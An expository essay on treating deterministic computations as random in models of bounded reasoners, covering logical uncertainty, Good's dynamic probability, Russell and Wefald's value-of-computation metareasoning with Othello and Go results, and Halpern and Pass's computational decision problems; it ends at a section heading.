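# Treating deterministic computations as random: uncertainty and chance in models of bounded reasoners

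## Unfinished calculations and chance events

Decision theory and artificial intelligence use models of bounded reasoners, which are agents, human or machine, with limited time or memory for working out what follows from what they know. A bounded reasoner often has to act before it has finished a calculation, even though mathematics already fixes the answer. Many models assign a probability distribution to the possible answers, as a gambler would for a throw of dice. The statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about the problem from 1950 onwards, gave the example of someone who has not computed the millionth digit of π. That person can sensibly bet as if the probability of a 7 were 0.1, although every run of a correct program will give the same digit.

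For a single bet, a digit of π that the bettor has not calculated is like a roll of a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9. A ticket that pays $1 on a 7 is worth ten cents in either case to anyone who knows nothing more about the die or π. The die ticket is worth ten cents because the die is symmetrical, while the π ticket is worth ten cents because sevens make up about a tenth of the digits that people have computed and the bettor has no quick way of guessing where they fall. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose that a good reasoner with no relevant knowledge about a mathematical claim should go by how often similar claims are true. They would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9.

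Unlike a die, a deterministic program gives the same result every time it is run. Suppose a ticket pays $1 only if two results are both 7. For two rolls of a ten-sided die, the ticket is worth one cent (0.1 × 0.1 × $1). For two runs of a program that prints the millionth digit of π, it is worth ten cents to a bettor who doesn't know the digit. A bettor who treated the two runs as independent would sell the ticket for a tenth of that value.

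The two cases also differ in whether thinking alone can resolve the uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with one wire going in and one coming out, and an onlooker who knows what program it runs. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss he did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and he has not had time to work that out. He can work out the digit's parity just by thinking, but he has to look to find out how the coin landed. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation, without any new observation.

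Nobody knows the result of a fair roll beforehand, but anyone with an ordinary computer can find the millionth digit of π. Suppose that the digit is not a 7, and that a bookmaker who has computed it sells the reasoner a ticket on 7 for ten cents. The reasoner is certain to lose the money, because a 7 in that place would contradict arithmetic. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the reasoner would accept each one but together they lose money whatever happens. Here a single ticket is enough. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that, on the classical definition, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin under a cup will also win money, but he has not made a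 Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way.

All these differences concern what the number 0.1 describes, which for the die is a chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, philosophers disagree about what chance ultimately is but largely agree on how it behaves. Chance is objective, so it does not depend on anyone's beliefs or evidence. It belongs to the process that produces an outcome, and duplicate trials of that process have the same chances. Anything with some chance of happening is possible. A rational bettor who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no better information, adopts that chance as their degree of belief in the outcome.

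Running a program for π is also a process, but its chance of producing a 7 can only be 0 or 1. A bettor who does not know which can give these two possibilities weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The single ticket's price is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the double ticket's price is 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. With the die, the bettor knows that the chance is 0.1, so the double ticket's price is 0.1² = 0.01.

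The die is arguably deterministic as well, since on the conventional view classical physics has no basic probabilities. Bloom and Demski make the same point in *Logical Uncertainty* about a coin that landed heads: given the air currents and the muscles that threw it, the probability of tails was zero. A radioactive atom could replace the die in the example, because its decay is among the best candidates for real chance. But even a deterministic die differs from a program. Two throws start from slightly different positions, which somebody would have to measure, whereas two runs of a program start from exactly the same state, which the onlooker can already see in full.

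### Logical omniscience

Uncertainty about how the coin landed is empirical, while uncertainty about the digit is logical. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation, or the truth of a mathematical statement, when what one knows already determines the answer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an extreme case, an agent that knows the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions but can infer the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent could be certain which universe it lives in and still be unsure of most of what happens there.

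Standard probability theory cannot represent an agent that is uncertain about the result of an unfinished calculation, because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* argues for this using the example φ, the statement that the millionth digit of π is a 7.

1. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so (1 + 1 = 2) ⇒ φ.
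2. Whenever A ⇒ B, the laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.
3. If φ is false, the same steps applied to its negation give Pr(not φ) = 1, so Pr(φ) = 0.

Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a remote digit of π has a certain value. To obey the laws of probability, a reasoner must price the ticket at either a dollar or nothing, even if it has not computed the digit and cannot tell which price is right. The statistician Leonard Savage saw that this is odd in practice, because a person who has to risk money on such a digit would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

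The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's puzzle in 1967. His remedy, like several others, relaxes the inequality in the second line until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this does not settle what probability to assign before then. A rule that only suspends the inequality would allow a probability of 0.8 for the digit as well as 0.1.

Giving an unfinished calculation a sensible probability is not enough if the rest of the theory stays the same. Bloom and Demski illustrate this with a bet on whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd. The reasoner gives each answer a probability of 0.5. One of the answers is false, and in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, including the statement that the reasoner will win $1 billion. The bet therefore seems to be worth at least $500 million. This absurd result comes from combining a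 partial belief with a complete set of logical consequences. Anyone who could draw every consequence of both answers would already know which one was false. A model of a bounded reasoner therefore has to leave out some of those consequences, and much of the disagreement between models is about which ones.

### Three meanings of "treating as random"

People who say that a model treats a computation as random may mean any of the following:

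1. The reasoner gives the result a probability.
2. The model describes the run as an experiment with a known distribution of outcomes.
3. The model assumes that results vary between runs, or that the results of different calculations are independent of each other.

Assigning a probability to the result of a calculation does not imply that the calculation is random. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) make this point explicitly in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They consider a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. Its first term is 27, its second is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), and its third is an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third term. But about 30.1 percent (log₁₀ 2) of powers of 3 begin with a 1, so someone who must quickly assign a probability to "the first digit is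 a 1" should answer 0.301, assuming that no fast method does better. The researchers write that the statement is simply true or false and that "there are no random variables". The probability of 0.301 is a reasonable guess for someone without the time or resources to compute the digit.

It is often useful to go further and describe the run as an experiment. Suppose a seller offers the ten-cent ticket on the millionth digit and will wait while the buyer computes. If the buyer takes the ticket without computing, he gains nothing on average. If he computes first, there is a 0.1 probability that the digit will be a 7, in which case he buys the ticket and gains 90 cents; otherwise he declines. The calculation is therefore worth up to nine cents to him, and he can know this before he starts. An oil company uses the same arithmetic to decide whether to pay for a test well, and the arithmetic is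 valid for a single run with a sound distribution.

The difficulty with treating an unfinished calculation as a chance event with a known distribution is that the distribution reflects what the reasoner has worked out so far. It may be a poor one at first, and it changes as the work continues. A die's distribution, by contrast, depends on how the die is made, and thinking harder about the die does not change it.

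Assuming that results vary or are independent is different, because the reasoner can then lose money outright, as the seller of the double ticket would. The assumption is easy to make without noticing. A model that draws the outcome of a calculation from a distribution needs a rule for what happens when the calculation is repeated. Drawing again each time treats the calculation like the roll of a die, so a model of a deterministic program has to draw once and keep the result. Both rules give the same predictions for a single run, so a modeller who considers only one run may never have to choose between them.

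Hardly anyone who works on bounded reasoners objects to assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Researchers disagree about whether such a calculation counts as an experiment with a known distribution, and whether the concepts of variation and independence apply to it.

### The charge against earlier models

Critch and Krueger (2020) make the accusation most directly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. One research goal in the survey is a theory that would predict what a reasoner can do with a given amount of computation. They write that past models of bounded reasoners tend to assume that the reasoner will conflate uncertainty with randomness. They contrast these models with logical inductors, computable processes whose probabilities for mathematical statements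 serve as prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit. They say logical inductors avoid "the fallacy of treating the outputs of deterministic computations as random events".

Critch and Krueger make their charge of fallacy in one sentence, citing only *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013). They do not say which step in that model they consider fallacious, but a later historical note gives some indication. In it, they quote Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who conceded in 1991 that they treated deterministic computations as if they were stochastic experiments. Critch and Krueger then complain that many later attempts at axioms still have the agent use probability to model the outputs of unfinished computations.

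Taken literally, that complaint also applies to logical inductors, which give probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations. If late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor comes to assign about 10 percent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, just as Good's bettor would. To separate the criticised models from logical inductors, the complaint must be about more than the use of probabilities. It must concern either the experiment with its known distribution or the assumption that results vary and are independent. The remark about conflating uncertainty with randomness best fits the assumption that results vary, though Critch and Krueger do not make this distinction.

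Andrew Critch also co-wrote *Logical Induction* with four others, so the verdict favors a model he helped to build. This does not make it wrong, and he and Krueger acknowledge that the theory of logical inductors sets no upper bound on what such a reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of how much computation it will need for a task. But the charge is brief and its target is unclear, and whether it holds depends on how each of the models works.

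I. J. Good, and later Russell and Wefald, treat a calculation as an experiment and use its possible results to decide whether it is worth running. Halpern, Pass and Seeman include the unknown answer in the state of the world, and accept that in some of their states a composite number counts as prime. In complexity theory and cryptography, a sequence produced by a deterministic rule is pseudorandom if no observer with a given limit on computation can distinguish it from a random one, so whether a sequence looks random depends on the observer's computing power. The theory of logical induction allows a reasoner's probabilities to violate the laws of probability for a time, provided that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. The theory of bounded inductive rationality concerns rewards instead of beliefs. Its agents keep testing efficiently computable decision rules and follow those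 that deliver the rewards predicted for them.

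## Calculation as an experiment: Good, Russell and Wefald

A reasoner who can stop thinking at any moment has to judge whether the next calculation is worth the time it takes before seeing the result. So Good, and later Russell and Wefald, assigned a probability distribution to the result, as an oil company does for a test well.

It is hard to see how a reasoner could make this decision without such a distribution. A logically omniscient reasoner would gain nothing from any calculation, because none could change its mind. An onlooker who already knew the answer could work out exactly how much the calculation would improve a bounded reasoner's choice, but the bounded reasoner cannot use that figure, because obtaining it requires doing the calculation.

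### Good's dynamic probability

Good began by weakening the axiom behind logical omniscience. In his 1950 version, the probability of a statement H given evidence E has to be 1 only after the reasoner has seen that E implies H. The probability of a 7 in the millionth place of π can therefore stay at 0.1 until the program finishes.

In a 1977 paper, Good used chess as his main example. The rules determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so a player with unlimited time would not need probabilities. A real player, human or computer, examines some of the possible continuations and forms an estimate that changes as the analysis goes deeper. Another minute of analysis will probably change the estimate little in a quiet position, but in the middle of an exchange of queens, looking one move further ahead may change it from a likely win to a likely loss.

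Good used the word "agitation" for the expected change in a position's value from one more unit of analysis. A program can use agitation to decide which positions to analyse further. Good described the change as a subjective random variable, meaning that the randomness is in the player's knowledge and not in the position.

*Selecting Computations*, by Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), traces the idea of applying decision theory to thinking itself to a 1968 paper by J. E. Matheson, who borrowed it from the theory of how much a decision maker should pay for information. Good independently proposed using it to control chess search in the same year. In 1971 he contrasted perfect or "type I" rationality with "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and other resources that thinking uses. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), describes type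 II rationality using two machines. An object-level machine carries out calculations that end in the choice of an action, and a meta-level machine controls which calculations it carries out. The agent has type II rationality if no other combination of thinking and acting would have left it better off.

### The value of a computation

Agitation measures how much an estimate is likely to change, but the change is useless to a player who would make the same move anyway. Russell and Wefald built their theory around the effect of a calculation on the final choice. They set it out in the article *Principles of metareasoning* and the book *Do the Right Thing*, both published in 1991. Metareasoning means deciding which calculations to run and when to stop and act.

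Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the book's third chapter, gives the definitions. The agent knows what each of its possible actions would lead to but is unsure how good the outcome would be. Write α for the action that looks best now, α_S for the action that will look best after a computation S, and U for the worth of an action to the agent. The benefit of the computation is

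Δ(S) = U(α_S) − U(α),

and its value is the benefit minus the cost of the time it takes:

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|).

Here |S| is the length of the computation, and TC converts a length of time into a cost. This assumes that the cost doesn't depend on which action the agent then takes. Since the agent doesn't know the benefit in advance, it uses the expected benefit.

Suppose that S can change the agent's estimate of only one action, and that this action is not the current favourite. If a is the estimated value of the favourite, x is the new estimate for the other action and p(x) is the probability density that the agent assigns to x, then

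E[Δ(S)] = ∫ₐ^∞ (x − a) p(x) dx.

The integral starts at a because any result below a leaves the agent's choice as it was and brings no benefit.

Suppose a game program values move A at 0.50 and move B at 0.48. A deeper search of B will return 0.60 with probability 0.4 or 0.40 with probability 0.6, which averages to the program's present estimate of 0.48. If the search returns 0.60, the program switches to B and gains 0.10. If it returns 0.40, the program plays A, as it would have done without searching. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the program should run the search only if the time it takes is worth less than 0.04.

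Searching A can also be worthwhile. Suppose that a deeper search would move A to 0.55 or 0.45 with equal probability. A rise to 0.55 brings no benefit, because the program would have played A anyway. After a fall to 0.45, the program plays B, which is worth 0.48, and avoids a loss of 0.03. The search is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, even though it helps only when it lowers the program's best estimate from 0.50 to 0.48. Russell and Wefald's definition handles this case correctly because it compares the two moves using the agent's estimates after the computation.

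The same example shows how the value of a computation differs from agitation, which is the expected size of the change in B's value, whether up or down. Here agitation is 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.096. If B started at 0.28 and could move to 0.40 or 0.20 with the same probabilities, its agitation would still be 0.096. But neither result would raise B to A's 0.50, so the search would have no value.

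An agent that follows the theory runs whichever computation has the highest expected value after costs, and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. It then takes the action that looks best. The difficulty lies in the word "value", because one calculation may be useful mainly for the calculations it makes possible. To value a single step exactly, the agent would have to consider every sequence of steps that might follow. Russell and Wefald avoided this with two simplifications:

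- The meta-greedy assumption is that the agent compares individual steps and does not plan whole sequences of them.
- The single-step assumption is that the agent values each step as though it would have to act immediately afterwards.

The single-step assumption can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose that A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 0.40, and that each step of search moves B up or down by 0.08 with equal probability. One step can raise B to 0.48 at most, so it cannot change the choice and appears to be worth nothing. But two steps up, which have probability 0.25, would raise B to 0.56, for a gain of 0.06. A plan to take a second step only if the first raises B therefore has an expected benefit of 0.015 and takes one and a half steps on average. The plan is worthwhile if the time spent on each step reduces the agent's utility by less than 0.01, but an agent that makes the single-step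 assumption never takes the first step. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledge that the assumption is untenable in general.

Estimating the value of a computation can also lead to an infinite regress, because the estimate is itself a computation. An agent could ask whether the estimate was worth making, then whether asking that was worthwhile, and so on. Frank (1994), in the MIT master's thesis *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, points out that trying to make a very good decision can be a bad decision. He argues that decision theory does not specify when a limited agent should use it, and that in any particular case the agent cannot know that applying the theory is better than guessing. Even some simple versions of the metareasoning problem are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every case.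 Russell and Wefald's simplifications stop the regress after one level, without solving it, by using a formula that takes so little computation that the agent can apply it without first asking whether it should.

### The Othello experiments

Russell and Wefald tested the simplified theory on Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs, to see whether it was useful in practice. A game program looks ahead through a tree of positions, called nodes. It estimates the value of positions at the edge of the tree with a formula called an evaluation function, then works back from these estimates to choose a move. The standard method, alpha-beta search, looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the choice.

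Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, instead expanded whichever node had the highest expected value of computation. In their 1989 paper, they report that it soundly beat an alpha-beta search while expanding significantly fewer nodes. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so MGSS* did better because of which positions it chose to examine.

MGSS* had to generate all the replies to a position at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from around 1990 that went online in 2013, extends the method so that the program can generate one reply at a time. The program then needs to estimate a position's value after looking at only some of the opponent's replies. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the position is worth the lowest of the values the replies lead to.

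Russell treats these values as independent draws from a distribution. If Q(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, the probability that the lowest of n draws is at most x is

1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ.

Suppose there are ten replies and the program has examined six. The lowest value so far is −1.7, on a scale where values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the four remaining replies has a probability of about 0.045 of being lower, so the probability that at least one is lower is 1 − 0.955⁴, or about 0.17. The program rates the position slightly below −1.7 to allow for this, and uses the same distribution to decide whether to examine a seventh reply. When no result could change the best move, the expected benefit is exactly zero and the program ignores the position, much as alpha-beta search would.

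Russell played the new program, MGSS2, against alpha-beta searches of two depths, again with a shared evaluation function. The games began from randomly generated positions, and the programs took turns playing black.

| Opponent | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Nodes searched by MGSS2 | Nodes searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

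At depth 6, MGSS2 searched about one node for every 60 that its opponent searched. Its six wins to two are much weaker evidence that it played better. If the two players were equally strong, a given player would do at least that well about one time in seven, and Russell had adjusted the program's cost of time so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta. He called the results preliminary. The table also gives nodes rather than seconds, so it leaves out the time MGSS2 spent deciding where to search. Still, a sixtyfold reduction in nodes is large, and it depended on expectations about searches the program had not yet run.

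The book also applies the method to problems with no opponent. Prasangsit (1999), in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*, summarises the chapter on heuristic search, in which an agent uses rough estimates to guide its search for a solution.

### A heuristic basis

Russell and Wefald concluded from these results that the method worked, but they did not claim to have justified it from first principles. They admitted that they were treating deterministic computations as stochastic experiments, and added that their results had "only a heuristic basis, strictly speaking". Critch and Krueger quote this passage from the book and a later one about dynamic probabilities, in which Russell and Wefald write that such estimates cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility. They leave open how to revise the axioms without making the agent incoherent, and say that practical results support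 their formulas.

The gap they describe is real. The usual arguments for maximising expected value assume an agent whose probabilities obey the probability axioms, and Russell and Wefald applied the rule to estimates that do not. Their program won at Othello while searching few nodes, but they could not show that an ideal bounded reasoner would follow their rule.

Their admission has little to do with whether results vary between runs. The value of searching B on a single run is 0.04, calculated without any assumption about what a second run would return.

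Eric Horvitz was developing a similar approach to medical decisions at about the same time. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that also went online in 2013, considers situations where a complete analysis is impossible. The reasoner may not know how an unfinished analysis will turn out, but may know how quickly its methods usually improve an answer. Horvitz proposed using this knowledge to weigh the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result.

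Two years later, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of computation and applied it to high-stakes medical decisions in a project called Protos. The program decided how precisely to calculate a probability before recommending an action. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of an illness is above 0.4, and a half-finished calculation has shown that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Finishing the calculation would give a more precise figure, but the doctor should treat the patient either way. If delay is harmful, the program should stop calculating and recommend treatment.

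### Metareasoning as a Markov decision process

Russell returned to the theory two decades later with Nicholas Hay, David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony. Hay and colleagues removed the single-step assumption by writing the whole problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty. Such a process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In their version the actions are computations:

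- A state is the list of results that the agent has obtained so far.
- In each state the agent can run another computation or stop.
- Running a computation costs a fixed amount c and adds its result to the list, with a probability that depends on the earlier results.
- Stopping gives the agent the expected value of whichever real action then looks best.

An optimal policy for this process maximises the expected value of the final action minus c times the number of computations. The probability of each result depends on the results so far. The model treats the result of a computation as a random variable but never draws a second value for it, because a list can contain each computation only once.

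In the simplest case that Hay and colleagues study, one option has a known value and another succeeds with an unknown frequency, initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the uncertain option. After s successes in n simulations, it estimates the probability of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the known option is worth 0.5, which is also the estimate for the uncertain option before any simulation. One success would raise that estimate to 2/3 and one failure would lower it to 1/3, so the first simulation is worth 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/2), or about 0.083.

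With a precise model, Hay and colleagues could prove limits on how long an optimal reasoner should think. The expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility deducted for each computation. If perfect information is worth 0.05 and c is 0.001, the best policy runs at most 50 computations on average. In the example with one uncertain option, the number of simulations also has a finite maximum. If the known option is worth 0.5 and c is 0.001, the best policy never runs more than 247 simulations.

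In other cases no such maximum exists. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If simulations of the uncertain option produce equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent has used some time but its beliefs are the same as at the start. If another simulation was worth the time then, it still is. A run of balanced results can therefore lead an optimal agent to spend more time on simulations than the decision was worth. This is rare, and the average time spent remains within the bound, but it means a long deliberation is not in itself evidence of a bad policy.

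Hay and colleagues also proved that whenever the single-step rule recommends another computation, an optimal agent would compute too. The rule can stop too early, however, as in the example where B needed two steps to overtake A. They proposed a "blinkered" rule that considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same action. In a test with 25 options and 1,000 trials, it did significantly better than the other policies, including the single-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

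#### Simulations and slot machines

The model also corrected a popular analogy between simulations and pulls of a slot machine. Since 2006, many programs for the board game Go had chosen their moves with UCT, a method based on the mathematics of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and tries to win as much as possible over many pulls. A Go program uses UCT to decide which move to simulate next, and each simulation plays a partly random sequence of moves to the end of the game.

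A gambler who tries a bad slot machine loses money on that pull, but a Go program that simulates a bad move loses only time, and usually no more than it would spend on a good move. Bandit methods are designed for the gambler's problem, so they examine unpromising moves too little. They also have no rule for when to stop, because the theory assumes an endless series of pulls, while a program eventually has to make its move.

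In a standard bandit problem, a gambler can score each machine using only that machine's record and always pull the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that this method fails for computations because the options interact. In their example, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and a third has a known value. Finding out the exact value of either of the first two reduces the payoff by 0.2.

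If the known option is very poor, the agent should start by examining the first uncertain option. This plan is worth 0.05 more than choosing at once, while starting with the second is worth about 0.01 more. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which gains 0.20 over choosing at once, compared with about 0.14 for starting with the first. The value of examining the uncertain options therefore depends on the known option, even when the uncertain options themselves stay the same.

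Hay and colleagues tested their approach in a modified version of Pachi, a leading Go program at the time. They used the value of information to choose simulations at the current position and UCT deeper in the tree. On a 9 × 9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting, the modified program almost always did better than the UCT version once they had chosen a suitable cost per simulation. It did best with a limit of 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64 percent of games. Part of the advantage came from stopping early on easy moves and saving the unused simulations for later ones. Early stopping led to poor moves when the limit was very low, and the saved simulations helped little when it was very high.

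Simulations of this kind resemble rolls of Good's ten-sided die more closely than a search of an Othello position does. A program that plays out random moves can get a different result each time, so independent draws are a natural model for its simulations. The Othello search involves a fixed set of values that the program has not yet looked at, so modelling them as independent draws is an assumption.

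### Rationing the reasoning of language models

Deciding when to stop thinking has become an expensive problem for users of reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each additional step takes computing time, and it may correct a mistake, change nothing or lead the model away from a right answer. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces the idea of choosing computations by their effect on later decisions back to Russell and Wefald. It credits De Sabbata and colleagues with applying the value of computation to selective reasoning in language models in 2024. Such an objective rewards improvement in the answer and penalizes the amount of reasoning used to produce it.

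A model with a fixed budget for a set of questions should use the next thousand words where they are likely to help most. Suppose they would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.91 on one question and from 0.40 to 0.55 on another. The model should use them on the second question, even though it is more likely to answer the first correctly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not allocate their computation across questions this way.

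*MetaCtrl* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single question. It describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, because further computation is worthwhile only when its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses. The value of continuing changes as the reasoning unfolds, so a length limit set in advance will be too short for some problems and too long for others. The paper proposes a separate controller that repeatedly reassesses whether the model should continue.

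Some evidence suggests that making these choices explicitly improves results. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares an agent that reasons about how to use its computing with agents under direct control, on four benchmarks and with three frontier models. The agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and often kept improving with a larger budget where direct control levelled off. But it also used more of its budget, so part of the gain may come from doing more computation rather than from choosing it better. The experiment supports metareasoning in a broad sense but does not directly test Russell and Wefald's formula. It also shows how Frank's regress can arise in practice, since deciding what to do next becomes a substantial task of its own as runs get longer.

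Language models usually choose words by random draws, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. Describing further reasoning as a chance experiment is therefore more literally accurate for language models than it was in Othello. The distribution of results still depends on the question, and a controller has to estimate that distribution before the reasoning happens.

### Where the distributions come from

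All these methods require a probability for each possible result of a calculation, such as the 0.4 in the two-move example. The mathematics of expected value does not supply these probabilities, so programmers usually take them from the results of earlier calculations. For MGSS*, Russell and Wefald collected data from Othello on how the value of a position's best successor compared with the estimate for the position. Russell used the mean and standard deviation of these data to work out the distribution for individual replies in MGSS2.

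This is a reasonable way to assign a probability to the result of a calculation that nobody has run. If similar searches raised a move's value to 0.60 in 40 percent of past cases, and nothing distinguishes the present search from those, then 0.4 is a sensible probability that this search will do the same. It has the same kind of support as the 30.1 percent probability that an enormous power of 3 begins with a 1. If the program uses accurate frequencies, its estimates of how much such searches help will be right on average over many searches.

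Errors in the frequencies can lead to a measurable loss. Suppose the program uses a frequency of 0.4 for the 0.60 result, but in the type of position it is playing, the search returns 0.60 only a tenth of the time and 0.40 otherwise. The average benefit of a search is then 0.01 instead of 0.04. If each search uses resources worth 0.02, the program will keep searching and lose an average of 0.01 each time.

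A program can detect this by recording how much its searches improve its decisions. Russell and Wefald had begun experiments with this kind of learning by 1989, and Russell suggests it for complex problems where nobody can derive a formula for the value of a computation. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths argue that people similarly learn to predict how well each mental strategy will perform, then choose the one that best balances benefits against time and effort. Their model accounts for classic findings on human reasoning from several domains.

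Some methods need less information about past results. Hay and colleagues had no prior distributions for Go, so they used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. It works for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. But the samples for a move must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and they acknowledge that this does not strictly hold in their program. UCT changes which continuations it explores as it learns, so later simulations come from a different distribution. They justified the method by the fact that the program still played well.

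Statistics from past searches also do not show that one result is independent of another. Russell assumed that the values of different replies were independent given their distribution. He noted that a program could revise the distribution as it examined more replies, but found the results adequate without this. If the replies share a weakness on the board, the 17 percent figure in the earlier example will be wrong even when the statistics for individual replies are perfect. The statistics do not show which past searches resemble the present one either, so the programmer has to decide. An opponent who knows the program's habits can steer the game towards positions where the comparison is misleading.

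## Writing the answer into the state of the world: Halpern, Pass and Seeman

Russell and Wefald's agent decides after each step whether to go on calculating. In the model of Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, two computer scientists at Cornell University, the agent instead decides once, at the start, by choosing a program that calculates and acts for it. The longer the program takes, the lower the agent's utility. Halpern and Pass (2008) set out the idea for games in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. They call these games machine games because each player's move is to choose a machine. Halpern and colleagues review the single-agent version in the paper that Critch and Krueger cite for the fallacy.

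The 2008 paper opens with a bet on whether a random odd number is prime. The player wins $2 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for giving up. Standard game theory ignores the effort of calculating, so it implies that the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar once the number was long enough, because working out the answer would take more effort than the extra dollar is worth.

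Some familiar results of game theory fail when computation reduces a player's utility. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone) is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, suppose that running a program that randomises reduces utility more than running one that always plays the same move. Against any given opponent, some fixed move does at least as well and reduces utility less, so neither player will randomise. Two fixed moves are not an equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch and win, so the game has no equilibrium.

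A penalty for using memory can also create an equilibrium. When two players know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, the standard theory has them betray each other in every round. If using memory lowers a player's payoff and later rounds matter less, "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous move, becomes an equilibrium in long games. Any departure that would otherwise be profitable requires more memory, and the penalty for that memory is larger than the gain.

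### Before and after seeing the number

In one example in *Algorithmic Rationality*, the player chooses a program before an odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 is drawn uniformly at random. The payoffs are again 2 for a right answer, −1,000 for a wrong one and 1 for passing, and any program that runs long enough to test the number has 2 deducted from its payoff. About 2.9 percent of the odd numbers in this range are prime, so a program that always answers "composite" would be right about 97 percent of the time. It would need to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time to beat passing, so the best program always passes.

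The 2.9 percent is a chance in the ordinary sense, because another draw could produce a number with a different answer. The player is unsure which number will come up but knows how every program behaves on every number. Halpern and Pass defend this assumption for players with enough experience of the programs, and they do not count the effort of finding the best one against the player.

The model no longer works if the player sees the number before choosing a program. One very short program prints "prime" and another prints "composite", so one of them gives the right answer with almost no computation, and a player who knows all of mathematics would pick it. Halpern and Pass represent a player who sees the number but doesn't know whether it is prime by making the answer depend on an unknown state of nature.

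### The parts of the decision problem

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, define a computational decision problem by eight parts:

- S is the set of states of nature.
- T is the set of types. A type is the information the agent starts with, such as the number it has to test.
- A is the set of actions, here "prime", "not prime" and "pass".
- Pr is a probability distribution over combinations of a state and a type.
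- 𝓜 is the set of programs the agent can choose from. Formally they are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.
- C is the complexity function. C(M, s, t) is the complexity of program M on input t in state s. It can measure time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it.
- O is the output function. O(M, s, t) is what M prints on input t in state s.
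- u is the agent's utility, which depends on the state, the type, the action and the complexity.

The agent chooses the program M with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all states and types

Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)).

Mathematically, a deterministic program's output and running time depend only on the program and its input, but in this sum they also depend on the state s, to which the agent assigns probabilities.

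### The primality bet

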